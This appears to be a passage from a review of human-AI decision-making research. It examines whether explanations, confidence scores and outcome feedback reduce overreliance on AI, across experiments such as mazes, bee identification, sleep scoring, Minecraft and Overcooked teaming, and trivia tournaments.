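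Vasconcelos and colleagues expected people to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If so, explanations should help most when the task is hard to do alone and the explanation is easy to check. Their first experiment, with 340 people, supported this. The explanation, a highlighted path through a maze, had no clear effect on overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In 50-by-50 mazes, it reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also raised overall accuracy.

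In the second experiment, another 170 people saw the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"). They accepted more wrong suggestions on the medium and hard mazes than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. The directions contained the same information as the highlights but took more effort to check. This is the strongest evidence that verifiability matters, because the difference between directions and highlights cannot come from the content of the explanation.

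The researchers also tried to make errors impossible to miss. They showed 15 people a path that turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. But a system could produce that display only if it could already detect its own errors, so it would have little need for a reviewer.

In an experiment with 114 people, overreliance was also lower when a right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. People also valued the explanations that helped them. When they could choose between more pay and more help, they gave up more credits to see highlighted paths in medium mazes than in easy ones, and they gave up more for highlights than for written directions.

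Mazes are unusually favourable to explanations, because every wrong answer came with a visible fault. Even so, Fok and Weld point out that a path through a wall proves only that this path fails, since another might still work. A single valid path also wouldn't show which exit is nearest. They predict that people would need to see the shortest path to every exit to answer that question.

### What verifiability leaves unexplained

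Explanations helped with the hardest cases in mazes, but Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found that explanations helped only with the easiest cases. In their experiment, 200 people read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, such as surgeon or professor. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and about half also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against it. The researchers analysed 14 biographies that the AI got wrong. They rated a biography as harder if people disagreed more about it without AI help.

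On easy biographies, people with highlights were less likely to accept wrong predictions. This benefit shrank as difficulty rose (p = 0.04 for the interaction), and on the hardest biographies people with highlights accepted slightly more wrong predictions. The corresponding interaction for accuracy was not significant (p = 0.12), so the pattern needs confirming.

The two results are compatible because the tasks were hard in different ways. A large maze takes more work, but anyone who does the work will find the right exit, and a highlighted path saves most of that work. A hard biography is ambiguous, and highlights can't resolve the ambiguity for a reader who doesn't know which clues are decisive. Whether people can check an answer therefore depends on their knowledge as well as the type of explanation. Highlights may help knowledgeable readers by reminding them to use what they know. Such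 a reminder could be useful because, even on easy biographies, people chose the wrong answer more often when the AI suggested it than when they worked alone.

The benefit of showing people similar examples is harder to reconcile with the theory, since an example rarely proves that an answer is right. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) found that such examples helped teams achieve complementary performance, while feature-based explanations increased overreliance. Chen and colleagues suggest that people override an AI by using their intuitions about the answer, the features and the AI's limitations.

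Examples increased overreliance on the AI in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024), which asked 1,200 crowd workers to identify three similar species of wild bee. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its prediction and confidence agreed with it 52% of the time. Those who also saw three similar photographs agreed 63% or 69% of the time, depending on how the system chose the photographs. The species differ in the colour and fuzziness of their bodies, which most participants had probably never had to compare, so they may have taken similar bees with the same label as proof that the AI was right. None of the explanations made people noticeably more accurate overall than predictions alone.

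Written arguments about LSAT questions did not improve accuracy in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, but rationales for the same kind of question did in the later one by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues. People in both experiments could compare the explanation with the passage, so being able to check an explanation does not guarantee that it will help.

An explanation may also help by making people think harder. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments in which people received a suggested solution with no explanation, a full one or a partial one. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. The gaps may have made people engage with the problem, since leaving out part of an explanation should make it less useful if only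 ease of checking mattered. But Vasconcelos and colleagues note that the measures meant to make people think in *To Trust or to Think*, such as a forced wait before the explanation, also made people accept fewer right answers.

People may also use the effort an explanation saves to finish sooner instead of checking more carefully. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) tested several kinds of explanation in a game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce overreliance on the system and sometimes increased it, but people completed the tasks faster.

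Some answers can't be checked at the time, such as whether a borrower will default. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI gives the same advice. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, the usual definition counts accepting the advice as overreliance in only one case, although the reviewer couldn't tell them apart. Fok and Weld would judge reviewers by whether they relied on the AI only when it was more likely than they were to be right. The subjective criteria in the MIT Solve experiment posed the same problem.

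### Choosing which explanation to show

No explanation suits every case, so a system might do better to choose one for each decision. Bansal and colleagues tried a fixed rule that added reasons for the second-best answer when the AI's confidence was low, but it did not improve accuracy. In *Learning to Explain Selectively*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) trained a model to choose instead.

They used Quizbowl, a trivia game in which each question appears word by word, starting with obscure clues and ending with easy ones. Players can interrupt at any point to answer. They gain ten points if they are right and lose five if they are wrong, so they need to judge when they know enough. In this version, players always saw an AI's current best guess. The system could add any of the following:

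- the AI's five most likely answers, with its confidence in each
- four similar questions from its training data
- highlights on influential words in the current question or in the similar ones
- advice on whether to answer now or wait.

These options combined to make 20 displays. Before each question, the model estimated how well the player would do with each display, using the question, the AI's confidence and the player's record. It had to use displays that had worked well while still trying others often enough to learn whether they were better. The researchers scored players by their estimated chance of beating an opponent. A right answer halfway through a question earned 0.3 points, and one at the end earned 0.05.

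Feng and Boyd-Graber tested the system with 20 trivia enthusiasts, who played 144 questions against each other, and 20 crowd workers, who each answered 60 questions alone. The enthusiasts scored highest with selected explanations. With these, they beat both the AI playing alone and players who saw every explanation, and their lead over those players grew during the tournament.

Crowd workers who saw only the AI's guesses did much worse than the AI alone. Those who saw selected explanations roughly matched the AI, but did only slightly better than those who saw every explanation. In the tournament, the model that selected explanations took about 60 questions to reach stable choices. The crowd workers answered only 60 questions each, so the model may not have had time to learn which explanations helped them.

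Explanations seemed to help the crowd workers, but each average represents only about four people because 20 people were split across five conditions. The experts' results show only that selection worked better than the other displays. Feng and Boyd-Graber had promised the experts explanations, so they omitted the proposal-only condition for them. The score also combines speed with accuracy, so a gain could come from accepting right guesses sooner or from rejecting wrong ones.

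Verifiability does not fully account for the model's choices. The model came to choose highlights on the question over similar past questions, although a past question should give players more to check a guess against. In a race to answer first, a highlighted clue may be more useful because it quickly brings an answer to mind.

### Learning to judge the AI

An explanation that does not help with one case could still teach a reviewer something useful for later ones. Förster and colleagues tested this with their 573 participants, who guessed whether street pictures came from Berlin, Hamburg, Jerusalem or Tel Aviv and then saw the AI's answer. A group of 281 also saw which parts of the picture had most influenced that answer, such as red-brick buildings typical of Hamburg. The AI was right on 88% of test pictures, but participants never learned the true answers during the task.

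In the full sample, explanations had no significant effect on the number of right guesses, which averaged 5.3 out of ten. Benefits appeared only when the researchers split participants by whether they had visited Germany or Israel, which was the measure of prior knowledge. Explanations directly helped the 340 who had, and helped the 233 who had not by leading to more informative feedback. Both gains were weak and significant only at the 10% level.

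Explanations more clearly increased how much the less knowledgeable group felt they had learned (p < 0.05), but how much people felt they had learned was not significantly related to how well they scored. Förster and colleagues expected the direct effect on scores to be larger for people with less knowledge, but it was larger for those with more. This fits the finding by Ghai and colleagues that explanations helped people with high task knowledge label more accurately. Participants never had to accept or reject the AI's answers, so the experiment does not show whether they became better at catching its errors.

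The bee experiment directly tested whether people keep what they learn. Participants classified ten photographs alone, then ten with the AI's help, then ten more alone. Their accuracy on the last ten was about the same as on the first ten, whether or not they had seen explanations. Ten assisted photographs may have been too few for participants to learn much.

People may also need to find out whether the AI was right before they can learn when to doubt it. To examine this idea, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. Only ten of them had conditions with *outcome feedback*, meaning that participants saw the right answer after each case. The table compares teams with whichever partner did better alone, in standard deviations.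 A negative number means that the team did worse than that partner alone.

| Conditions | Number of results | Team compared with better partner | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without outcome feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with outcome feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with outcome feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

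When people had explanations, team results were 0.60 standard deviations higher in conditions with outcome feedback than in conditions without it (credible interval 0 to 0.94). Feedback made no clear difference when people had no explanations. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is.

The evidence for this is indirect. None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for other reasons. The positive estimate for explanations with feedback comes from 24 results, and its interval includes zero. It also compares teams with the better partner working alone, so it does not measure the effect of adding explanations to the proposals.

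Experiments suggest that feedback is not enough to make explanations useful. Bansal and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues both told participants the right answer after each case, and explanations still did not improve accuracy. Feedback is also not always necessary. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave it only during training, yet the highlighted paths helped on the later mazes, where people could see the errors for themselves. Feedback might matter more when an explanation only describes the model, because people could then learn which highlights tend to accompany errors.

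People can also learn to defer to an AI. In three studies with data on individual decisions, Berger and colleagues found that participants increasingly followed an AI that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals to learn from. Deferring more can raise the team's score even if people catch no more of the AI's errors.

### Professional reviewers and the timing of help

Crowd workers may lack the knowledge and motivation to use an explanation well. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) tested professionals on their usual work. Eight sleep scorers, all with at least four years' experience in sleep diagnostics, marked arousals in overnight recordings. Arousals are brief disruptions of sleep that show up in brain activity, and counting them helps doctors diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea.

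Each scorer worked with two versions of an AI. The opaque version only suggested where arousals began. The transparent version also showed its confidence over time, its threshold for reporting an arousal, the most likely starting point and the signals that had influenced it. Scorers used each version in two ways, either seeing the suggestions from the start or scoring the recording alone and then using the AI to check their work.

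Teams and the AI alone were both significantly more accurate than scorers alone, measured against the clinic's original annotations. At the checking stage, the median improvement in identifying individual arousals was about 30% greater with the transparent version than with the opaque one. Checking afterwards also gave more accurate total counts than having AI help from the start. Using the transparent version and checking afterwards both took more time, and most scorers preferred help from the start. Seven of the eight scorers said they would adopt the system with minor or no changes.

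The 30% figure is promising, but it comes from eight people. Kraft and colleagues planned an exact test that compares the observed differences with all 256 ways of reversing their signs. Even if all eight scorers change in the same direction, the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/256, or about 0.008. Only large and consistent effects are likely to reach significance. In their abstract, they call the advantage over unaided scorers significant, but they don't say this about the transparent version's advantage over the opaque one or claim that teams beat the AI alone.

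Another problem is that every scorer used the same recording for a given condition, so differences between conditions may reflect differences between patients. Over the full night, the AI found 95% of the arousals in the recording used for transparent checking, but 85% in the one used for opaque checking. Some of the analysis partly allows for this by comparing each team with the AI's own result, but one recording may also be easier for people to score.

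Comparing scorers with the clinic's annotations may favour the AI, because it learned from annotations in the same dataset. Only one expert annotated each recording, so a scorer who disagreed with the annotations was not necessarily wrong. The stronger case for help at the checking stage is practical, since scorers form their own judgement before the AI can anchor it, and the clinic can see what the AI changed. Whether that is worth the extra time depends on how harmful a missed arousal is.

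### Telling people where the AI is weak

The transparent system for sleep scoring showed both confidence scores and the reasons for each suggestion, so the scores alone may have produced much of its benefit. Scores are also easier to provide and quicker to read than reasons. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested whether simple information about an AI's reliability helps people decide when to trust it.

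The 272 participants judged whether other people earned more than $80,000. One group had no AI, and the other four saw predictions from a model that was right on 32 of the 40 records. Of these four, one saw only the predictions, one was also told that the model was right 80% of the time, one also saw the model's confidence in each prediction, and one also saw the model's overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar people (for example, 82.5%).

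The researchers produced this last figure by training a second model to predict when the first would be wrong. The second model was a decision tree, which sorts cases into groups using a series of questions about them. For each record, the display showed how often the first model had been right about people in the same group. Participants did not see the questions, so they learned where the first model was weak but not why.

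| What people saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups were significantly more accurate than people without the AI. Both groups' average accuracy was also slightly above the AI's 80%. Knowing the AI's overall accuracy helped little, probably because people couldn't use it to judge which predictions were more likely to be right.

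Both kinds of case-by-case information could mislead. The researchers chose the records so that the display correctly suggested doubt about four of the AI's eight wrong predictions but made the other four look more reliable than they were. Compared with people who saw only predictions, both groups rejected more of the first four errors and accepted more of the other four. Behzad and colleagues suggest that showing accuracy on similar people calibrated trust slightly better than showing confidence, but the differences between these two groups were not significant. There is therefore little reason here to build a second model when a confidence score is available.

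The results from Behzad and colleagues fit the finding by Bansal and colleagues that explanations had no detectable benefit beyond that of confidence scores. But Behzad and colleagues did not test explanations of individual predictions, so their results do not show that confidence scores work better than reasons. Confidence scores also do not always help. In the bee experiment, people agreed with 52% of the AI's wrong predictions when they saw its confidence and 47% when they did not.

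### Showing the case against a proposal

Most explanations support the AI's proposal, so a reviewer has to think of the objections. Fok and Weld discuss an alternative in which the system presents evidence for and against several options without recommending one, and the person decides. The reviewer then has no recommendation to anchor on, but has to do more work. The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues lends this idea some support, because evidence alone produced gains, though these did not last once the raters had more practice.

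A less drastic change is to keep the recommendation and add evidence against it. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the highlights marked words that counted against the prediction as well as words that counted for it. This reduced overreliance when the biographies were easy but not when they were hard, which is when reviewers most need help. Reviewers who cannot tell which words matter may be no better at weighing evidence for both sides than for one.

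The bee experiment suggests that one-sided examples can be particularly misleading. The similar photographs all came from cases that the AI had classified in the same way, so they could only support its answer. Showing them increased agreement with wrong predictions by 11 to 17 percentage points compared with showing a prediction and confidence score. Two other displays marked visual features relevant to the prediction in green and irrelevant ones in red, and agreement with wrong predictions was five to seven points lower than with the prediction and confidence score. However, marking a feature as irrelevant does not give a reason to reject the answer, and the displays also differed in other ways. A direct test of whether one-sidedness misleads would show photographs of the AI's second choice alongside those of its first.

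## Team scores in tasks shared with an AI agent

In the experiments so far, people mostly judged one proposal at a time, and the task paused while they read the explanation. When a person and an AI agent work together continuously, the work continues while the person reads. A single team score then reflects both what the person learned from the explanation and what they neglected while reading it.

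### Plans for unmanned vehicles

Planning tasks give people some time to read explanations. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, asked participants to direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Participants completed three blocks of eight missions, each with a different level of detail. At the lowest level, they saw only the plans. The middle level added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and capabilities, in a text box and a chart. The highest level also listed what the agent was unsure about, such as how fog would affect speed.

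The recommended plan was wrong in three of eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports how often participants accepted right recommendations and rejected wrong ones. The last column of the table combines these rates, assuming that the second plan was right whenever the first was wrong.

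| What participants saw | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Implied team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Always following the agent would have given 62.5%. Reasons helped participants on both kinds of mission, unlike in the review and LSAT experiments, where gains on right advice and losses on wrong advice largely cancelled out. This is probably because participants knew things the agent had not considered. A list of the agent's reasons helps people with such knowledge see what the agent missed. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) gives the example of an agent that plans around three constraints, one of which the operator knows to be unimportant. Without the list, the operator might not realise that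 the plan could be better.

The highest level, which adds a statement of uncertainty, is a less clean test of reasons because such a statement works partly like a confidence score. It raised the rejection rate for wrong plans by another 14 percentage points, but the acceptance rate for right plans by only two. Participants also trusted the agent's recommendations more at this level than with plans alone, while rejecting more of its mistakes. Reasons without uncertainty made no significant difference to trust.

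Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time. In a later version of the experiment, Stowers and colleagues found that people took longer when they had more to read, but again performed best with the most information. All participants in the later version saw reasons, so it tested the value of adding predictions and uncertainty, not of adding reasons to a bare plan.

Adding detail to a reason can also undo its benefit. In an experiment with RoboLeader, an agent that suggested route changes for a convoy, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the message included a reason such as "Dense Fog". The benefit disappeared when the message also gave the age of the report. Fog reported an hour ago may have lifted, so the age gave people more to interpret without making clear which route was better. In a second experiment, where participants had information about both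 routes from the start, reasons had no clear benefit.

#### Separating the information from the recommendation

An explanation may help because it describes the agent's reasoning or because it contains information that would be useful even without a recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) separated these two effects in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. In each of 120 missions, 142 students had up to 60 seconds to choose between two vehicles by comparing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect each vehicle, allowing for obstacles such as traffic.

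One group saw only the basic facts. A second also saw charts with the adjusted scores for each vehicle, and a third saw how the system had calculated those scores. Everyone completed half the missions with a recommendation and half without. The system sometimes missed an obstacle or miscalculated its effect, so the charts could be wrong.

The charts made decisions faster and lowered perceived workload, probably because they spared participants some arithmetic. But they significantly improved the choice of vehicle only when they came with a recommendation. Participants were also worse at judging the charts' accuracy when they had a recommendation, which suggests that they checked less. An explanation can therefore save time and improve the average decision even when people examine it less closely.

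In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, by contrast, people did significantly better only when the assistant gave evidence without a judgement, but this assistant was often wrong. A recommendation helps more when it is usually right and the person has only a minute to work out the answer alone.

### Building a house against the clock

Reading explanations interferes with the task more directly when the person and the agent act at the same time. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) studied this in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build with blocks. A player and a simulated robot had to complete a four-level house of 89 pieces as fast as possible. Both could collect materials and exchange them through a shared chest, but only the player could build.

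The researchers compared three displays. One had no explanation, one described the robot's current decision in a short phrase, and one showed the decision tree that produced it, with the active branch highlighted. All three let the player see the game from the robot's viewpoint.

The first experiment tested whether the explanations helped people understand the robot. Forty-eight people watched recorded play, which stopped every two minutes for questions. Both explanations improved their understanding of the robot's decisions, but only the tree significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next. These people were only watching, so reading the explanations took no time away from building.

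In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience built the house once alone and then three times with the robot, once with each display. The researchers divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices by their solo building times. Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with no explanation or with the tree. Experts were significantly slower with explanations. The tree, which had given observers the best understanding, did not make either group faster.

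A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Let r be the seconds a message takes to read, s the seconds it saves when it leads the player to do something more useful, and q the share of messages that do so. The message is worth reading if

q × s > r

Suppose, with invented figures, that a useful message saves ten seconds, and that a phrase takes one second to read and a tree takes four. If 30% of messages are useful to a novice, each phrase saves two seconds on average (0.3 × 10 − 1), while each tree loses one (0.3 × 10 − 4). An expert who can already guess the robot's next move might find only 5% useful, and would lose an average of half a second on each phrase and three and a half seconds on each tree. A tree might be useful more often than a phrase, but it would save time overall only if it were useful more than 40% of the time.

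Paleja and colleagues give a similar account of the experts' results. They had programmed the robot to be helpful, so experts may have found its behaviour easy to anticipate. Half the participants also saw the robot's guess about what the player was doing, and experts were slower with this extra panel than without it. But the researchers did not measure reading time directly, and the explanations may have disrupted the experts' play in some other way. They also split the sample only after finding two clusters in the solo times. The resulting groups are small, and the opposite effects are less certain than they would be in a planned comparison.

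Both experts and novices rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when they saw its decision tree, so their ratings did not reflect the lost time.

### A cooking partner that announces its next step

The researchers had written the Minecraft robot's rules by hand, which made its behaviour easy to describe. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) instead used an agent that had learned to play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup in a cramped kitchen. One part of the agent chooses a subtask from a list of 12, such as fetching an onion or serving a soup, and another part makes the individual moves. The explanations described the chosen subtask.

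The agent makes this choice anew at every step of the game, ten times a second. In a pilot with eight students, a constant stream of subtasks proved overwhelming. The final system therefore sent a message only when one of four things happened:

- The player was blocking the agent's way.
- The agent chose a subtask essential to finishing a soup.
- The agent had travelled a certain distance since the last message.
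- The agent switched to a new subtask.

A template added the subtask's description to a phrase such as "I'm going to". At least six seconds passed between messages. Of the 38 participants, 14 saw each message as text at the bottom of the screen for four seconds, 10 heard the messages from a computer voice, and 14 received none. Everyone played four 80-second sessions in the same kitchen.

| Measure | No explanations | Explanations | p |
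|---|---|---|---|
| Game score | 125 ± 18 | 114 ± 23 | 0.136 |
| Improvement per session, in points | 4.6 ± 9.0 | 9.3 ± 7.5 | 0.087 |

The numbers after ± are standard deviations, which show how much individual players varied. Neither difference was statistically significant. Players who heard the messages improved by 11.2 points per session and those who read them by 8.0, but this difference was not significant either. The two groups' average scores were almost the same, at 116 and 113.

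Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent even if they do not help immediately. However, if improvement was roughly steady, the averages imply that the group with explanations went from about 100 points to 128, while the group without them went from 118 to 132. The first group improved faster but started lower, and on these estimates it never overtook the second. The explanatory messages may have distracted people at first, or random assignment may have put weaker players in that group. Longer play would be needed to show whether the faster improvement leads to a higher score.

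#### What 38 players can show

Explanations may have had an effect even though the result was not significant. Based on the reported averages and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on the score runs from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4. The experiment is therefore compatible with serious harm, no effect or a slight benefit, but it is evidence against a large benefit to the average score over four short sessions, at least for players like these. For improvement per session, the interval runs from a loss of about one point to a gain of about ten.

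The researchers calculate that they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.86 standard deviations, or about 18 points. They could easily have missed a smaller effect, such as a difference of ten points, which would still matter in a game where scores average about 120.

The participants were also mostly keen gamers, who rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average. Their lower scores with explanations only loosely resemble the experts' slower building in Minecraft. The Minecraft researchers measured how fast people performed the actual task, whereas general gaming experience is a weaker indicator of how well someone can predict this agent.

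Many things also affect a team's score, so an effect might show up sooner in other measures. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend counting conflicts as well, such as when teammates block each other or attempt the same subtask. Counting conflicts would suit Overcooked, where several of the messages were meant to prevent collisions. One player who heard them reported being blocked more in each successive session.

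#### Spoken messages and broken promises

The spoken messages were meant to let players keep their eyes on the kitchen. They got players' attention, whereas some players overlooked the text messages, and one noticed them only in the last session. But the spoken messages did not significantly reduce workload, and they weakened players' bond with the agent. Players who heard messages rated the bond at 3.2 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 for those who read them and 4.7 for those who received none (p = 0.003 across the three groups). This difference remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing 13 scales.

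They think the cause is how the agent makes decisions. A teammate who announces "I'm going to serve the soup" appears to make a commitment, but this agent may choose a different subtask a tenth of a second later. The message accurately describes the agent's choice at that moment but is a poor guide to what it will do. One player who read the messages noticed that the agent announced one action and then did another. Players who heard the messages would have noticed such reversals more easily.

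This explanation is plausible but untested. Only ten people heard the messages, and the voice varied with their browser and operating system, so an unpleasant voice could have lowered the ratings. A better test would give the same voice to an agent that keeps to its announced subtask for several seconds.

### Seeing a teammate's policy and changing it

If reading during play is the problem, designers can move the explanation to the breaks. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, using another version of Overcooked. Their 50 participants played four rounds with an agent in each of two kitchens. In one, a barrier forced the teammates to pass items to each other. In the other, they could work separately, but the game rewarded cooperation by giving more points for dishes that mixed ingredients.

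The researchers assigned ten people to each of five groups:

| Group | Agent's policy | Could players see it between rounds? | What changed between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tree | Decision tree | No | Nothing |
| Visible tree | Decision tree | Yes | Nothing |
| Player edits | Decision tree | Yes | Players could rewrite the tree |
| Agent retrains | Decision tree | Yes | The agent tried to improve the tree |
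| Neural network | Neural network | No | Nothing |

The first two groups played with the same agent, so comparing them isolates the effect of seeing its policy. Seeing the tree gave no measurable benefit in the game. Players studied the tree between rounds, so lost playing time cannot explain this result. But the trees had only two or three possible outcomes after the researchers removed redundant branches, and players may have learned as much by watching the agent play.

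Players in the second and third groups could see the AI's policy, but only the third group could change it, so comparing the two isolates the effect of editing. The third group could add or remove decisions, choose different actions and change how likely each action was, with no time limit. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, their best scores were significantly higher than the second group's, and they improved significantly over the four rounds. In the kitchen with the barrier, editing gave no significant advantage.

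The EluciDebug experiment did not allow this comparison. The tree-editing result suggests that the controls produced the gain and that the display was useful mainly because people could act on it. But nobody edited a tree without seeing it, so the study cannot show how much the controls depend on the display. Editing also gave players more time to think about strategy, which may explain some of the gain. With ten people in a group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit from seeing the tree.

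Some players could not make good use of the controls. Players familiar with decision trees improved more in the optional-cooperation kitchen, and usability ratings for the editing tool ranged from good to poor.

Teams playing with the neural network, which they could neither inspect nor change, scored significantly higher than all four tree groups in the kitchen with the barrier. In the second kitchen, they outscored every tree group except the one that edited the agent. The network was a better player from the start, averaging 295 points in simulations of the second kitchen against the tree's 171, so these results don't mean that hiding a policy helps. A designer who accepts a weaker agent in order to explain it may lose more points than the explanation can recover. Editing made up some of the difference in the second kitchen, but teams there still scored well below the 408 points that two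 simple programs achieved by sharing ingredients.

### Recording the human answer first

In continuous play, researchers rarely know what a person would have done without the agent. A quiz makes this easier to measure because play can pause for an answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments in which 23 experienced trivia players teamed up with AI agents. The format resembled the Quizbowl game that Feng and Boyd-Graber used.

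In the bonus rounds, the human teammates first agreed on an answer, which the researchers recorded. The team then saw guesses from two AI agents, each with a confidence score and a written explanation. The humans discussed the guesses and gave a final answer, and only the final answer counted towards the score.

Across 1,440 such decisions, accuracy rose from 42.8% for the first answer to 81.7% for the final one. Picking one of the two agents at random would have given 59.4%, and always picking a correct agent when there was one would have given 77.6%. The teams did better than even a perfect choice between their agents, partly because they kept 98% of their own correct answers. In 5.5% of cases, they reached a correct answer that neither the humans nor the agents had given at first.

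The same people answered the same question twice, so differences between teams or questions cannot explain the rise. But part of the rise may come from the extra discussion, which might have corrected some answers without AI help. The questions were also well suited to cooperation, because their writers designed them to exploit the different weaknesses of people and AI.

The agents' guesses, confidence scores and explanations all appeared after the first answer, so the rise measures their combined influence. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the explanations because no group saw the guesses without them. Recordings of the discussions suggest that explanations played a small part when teams revised their answers. Players cited agreement with or between the AI agents as the reason for 54.8% of these decisions, their own knowledge for 35.0% and an explanation for 4.4%, but they may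 not have mentioned everything that influenced them.

Teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. Gor and colleagues describe such results as correlations, because an agent may write better explanations for questions that are easier for it. They could test the effect of explanations by showing teams the AI's guesses on every question but its explanations on only a random half.

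In the faster rounds of the game, teams had no time to read explanations. An AI agent could interrupt the question and answer without asking its teammates, and a wrong answer could shut the whole team out of the question. Teams could silence an agent for the rest of the game, and the agent's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether they did. Eight of the nine teams gained points by silencing an agent, although they usually did it later than would have been ideal. Even without explanations, the agents' results gave teams useful evidence about when to rely on AI.

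## Trust, frustration and perceived accuracy

Explanations may also affect how long people keep reviewing an AI's proposals carefully. Reviewers may stop correcting a system if it frustrates them, or stop looking for errors if they trust it too much.

### How researchers measure trust

The simplest way to measure trust is a questionnaire. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants rated statements such as "The AI tool was reliable" on a seven-point scale. The statements come from S-TIAS, a three-item trust scale. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of how well people use AI, reports that S-TIAS scores change with a system's trustworthiness and predict whether people intend to rely on the system. It also warns that a trust score alone can't establish good judgement.

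Similar questions about trust can produce different answers. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested six kinds of decision support with 108 people who planned meals for diabetes with an AI's help. Among the 18 people who received written explanations, the average rating of the system's reliability rose from 4.7 to 5.6 (p = 0.048), but the average trust rating did not change significantly (5.2 to 4.9). The S-TIAS trust scale treats reliability as part of trust, so a researcher who asked only about reliability would have reported a gain in trust.

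Researchers can also ask people what percentage of a system's answers are right. Comparing this estimate with the true figure shows whether people overestimate or underestimate the system's accuracy. But a reviewer who correctly estimates 80% may still accept the wrong answers and reject some of the right ones.

A third approach is to observe behaviour, for instance by counting how often people agree with wrong outputs. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) uses two broader measures. The agreement fraction is how often people's final answers match the AI's, and the switch fraction is how often they adopt its answer after first disagreeing. Suppose a reviewer's own answer matches the AI's in 80 of 100 cases, and the reviewer switches to the AI's answer in five of the other 20. The agreement fraction is 85% and the switch fraction is 25%. High agreement may just mean that the reviewer and the AI tend to reach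 the same answers on their own. Raees and Papangelis similarly point out that a person may trust a system because it agrees with them, without assessing its advice.

Higher trust helps only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. If an AI is right less often than its reviewers, trusting it more will usually make their decisions worse. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, written explanations were highly convincing to people without AI experience but led to as much unwanted trust as warranted trust.

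### Frustration with a weak classifier

Smith-Renner and colleagues ran their email experiment twice, with 180 new participants each time. The first classifier labelled 76.5% of test emails correctly. The second, trained on 200 emails, labelled 94.4% correctly and mislabelled two of the 20 emails that participants reviewed.

Both experiments compared the same six groups, which differed in whether people saw highlighted words and whether they gave feedback on labels, on words or not at all. Each group had about 30 people. The table shows the share who agreed at least slightly that using the classifier would frustrate them, and the share who agreed at least slightly that they would trust it to sort the emails.

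| Explanation | Feedback | Weaker model: frustrated | Weaker model: trusted it | Stronger model: frustrated | Stronger model: trusted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50% | 57% | 7% | 90% |
| None | Labels | 27% | 73% | 20% | 70% |
| None | Words | 23% | 77% | 20% | 63% |
| Highlights | None | 73% | 30% | 23% | 73% |
| Highlights | Labels | 62% | 38% | 27% | 77% |
| Highlights | Words | 48% | 45% | 10% | 83% |

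With the weaker classifier, people who saw highlights but could not give feedback were the most frustrated and the least trusting. Highlights significantly increased frustration, and giving feedback significantly reduced it (p < 0.001 for both).

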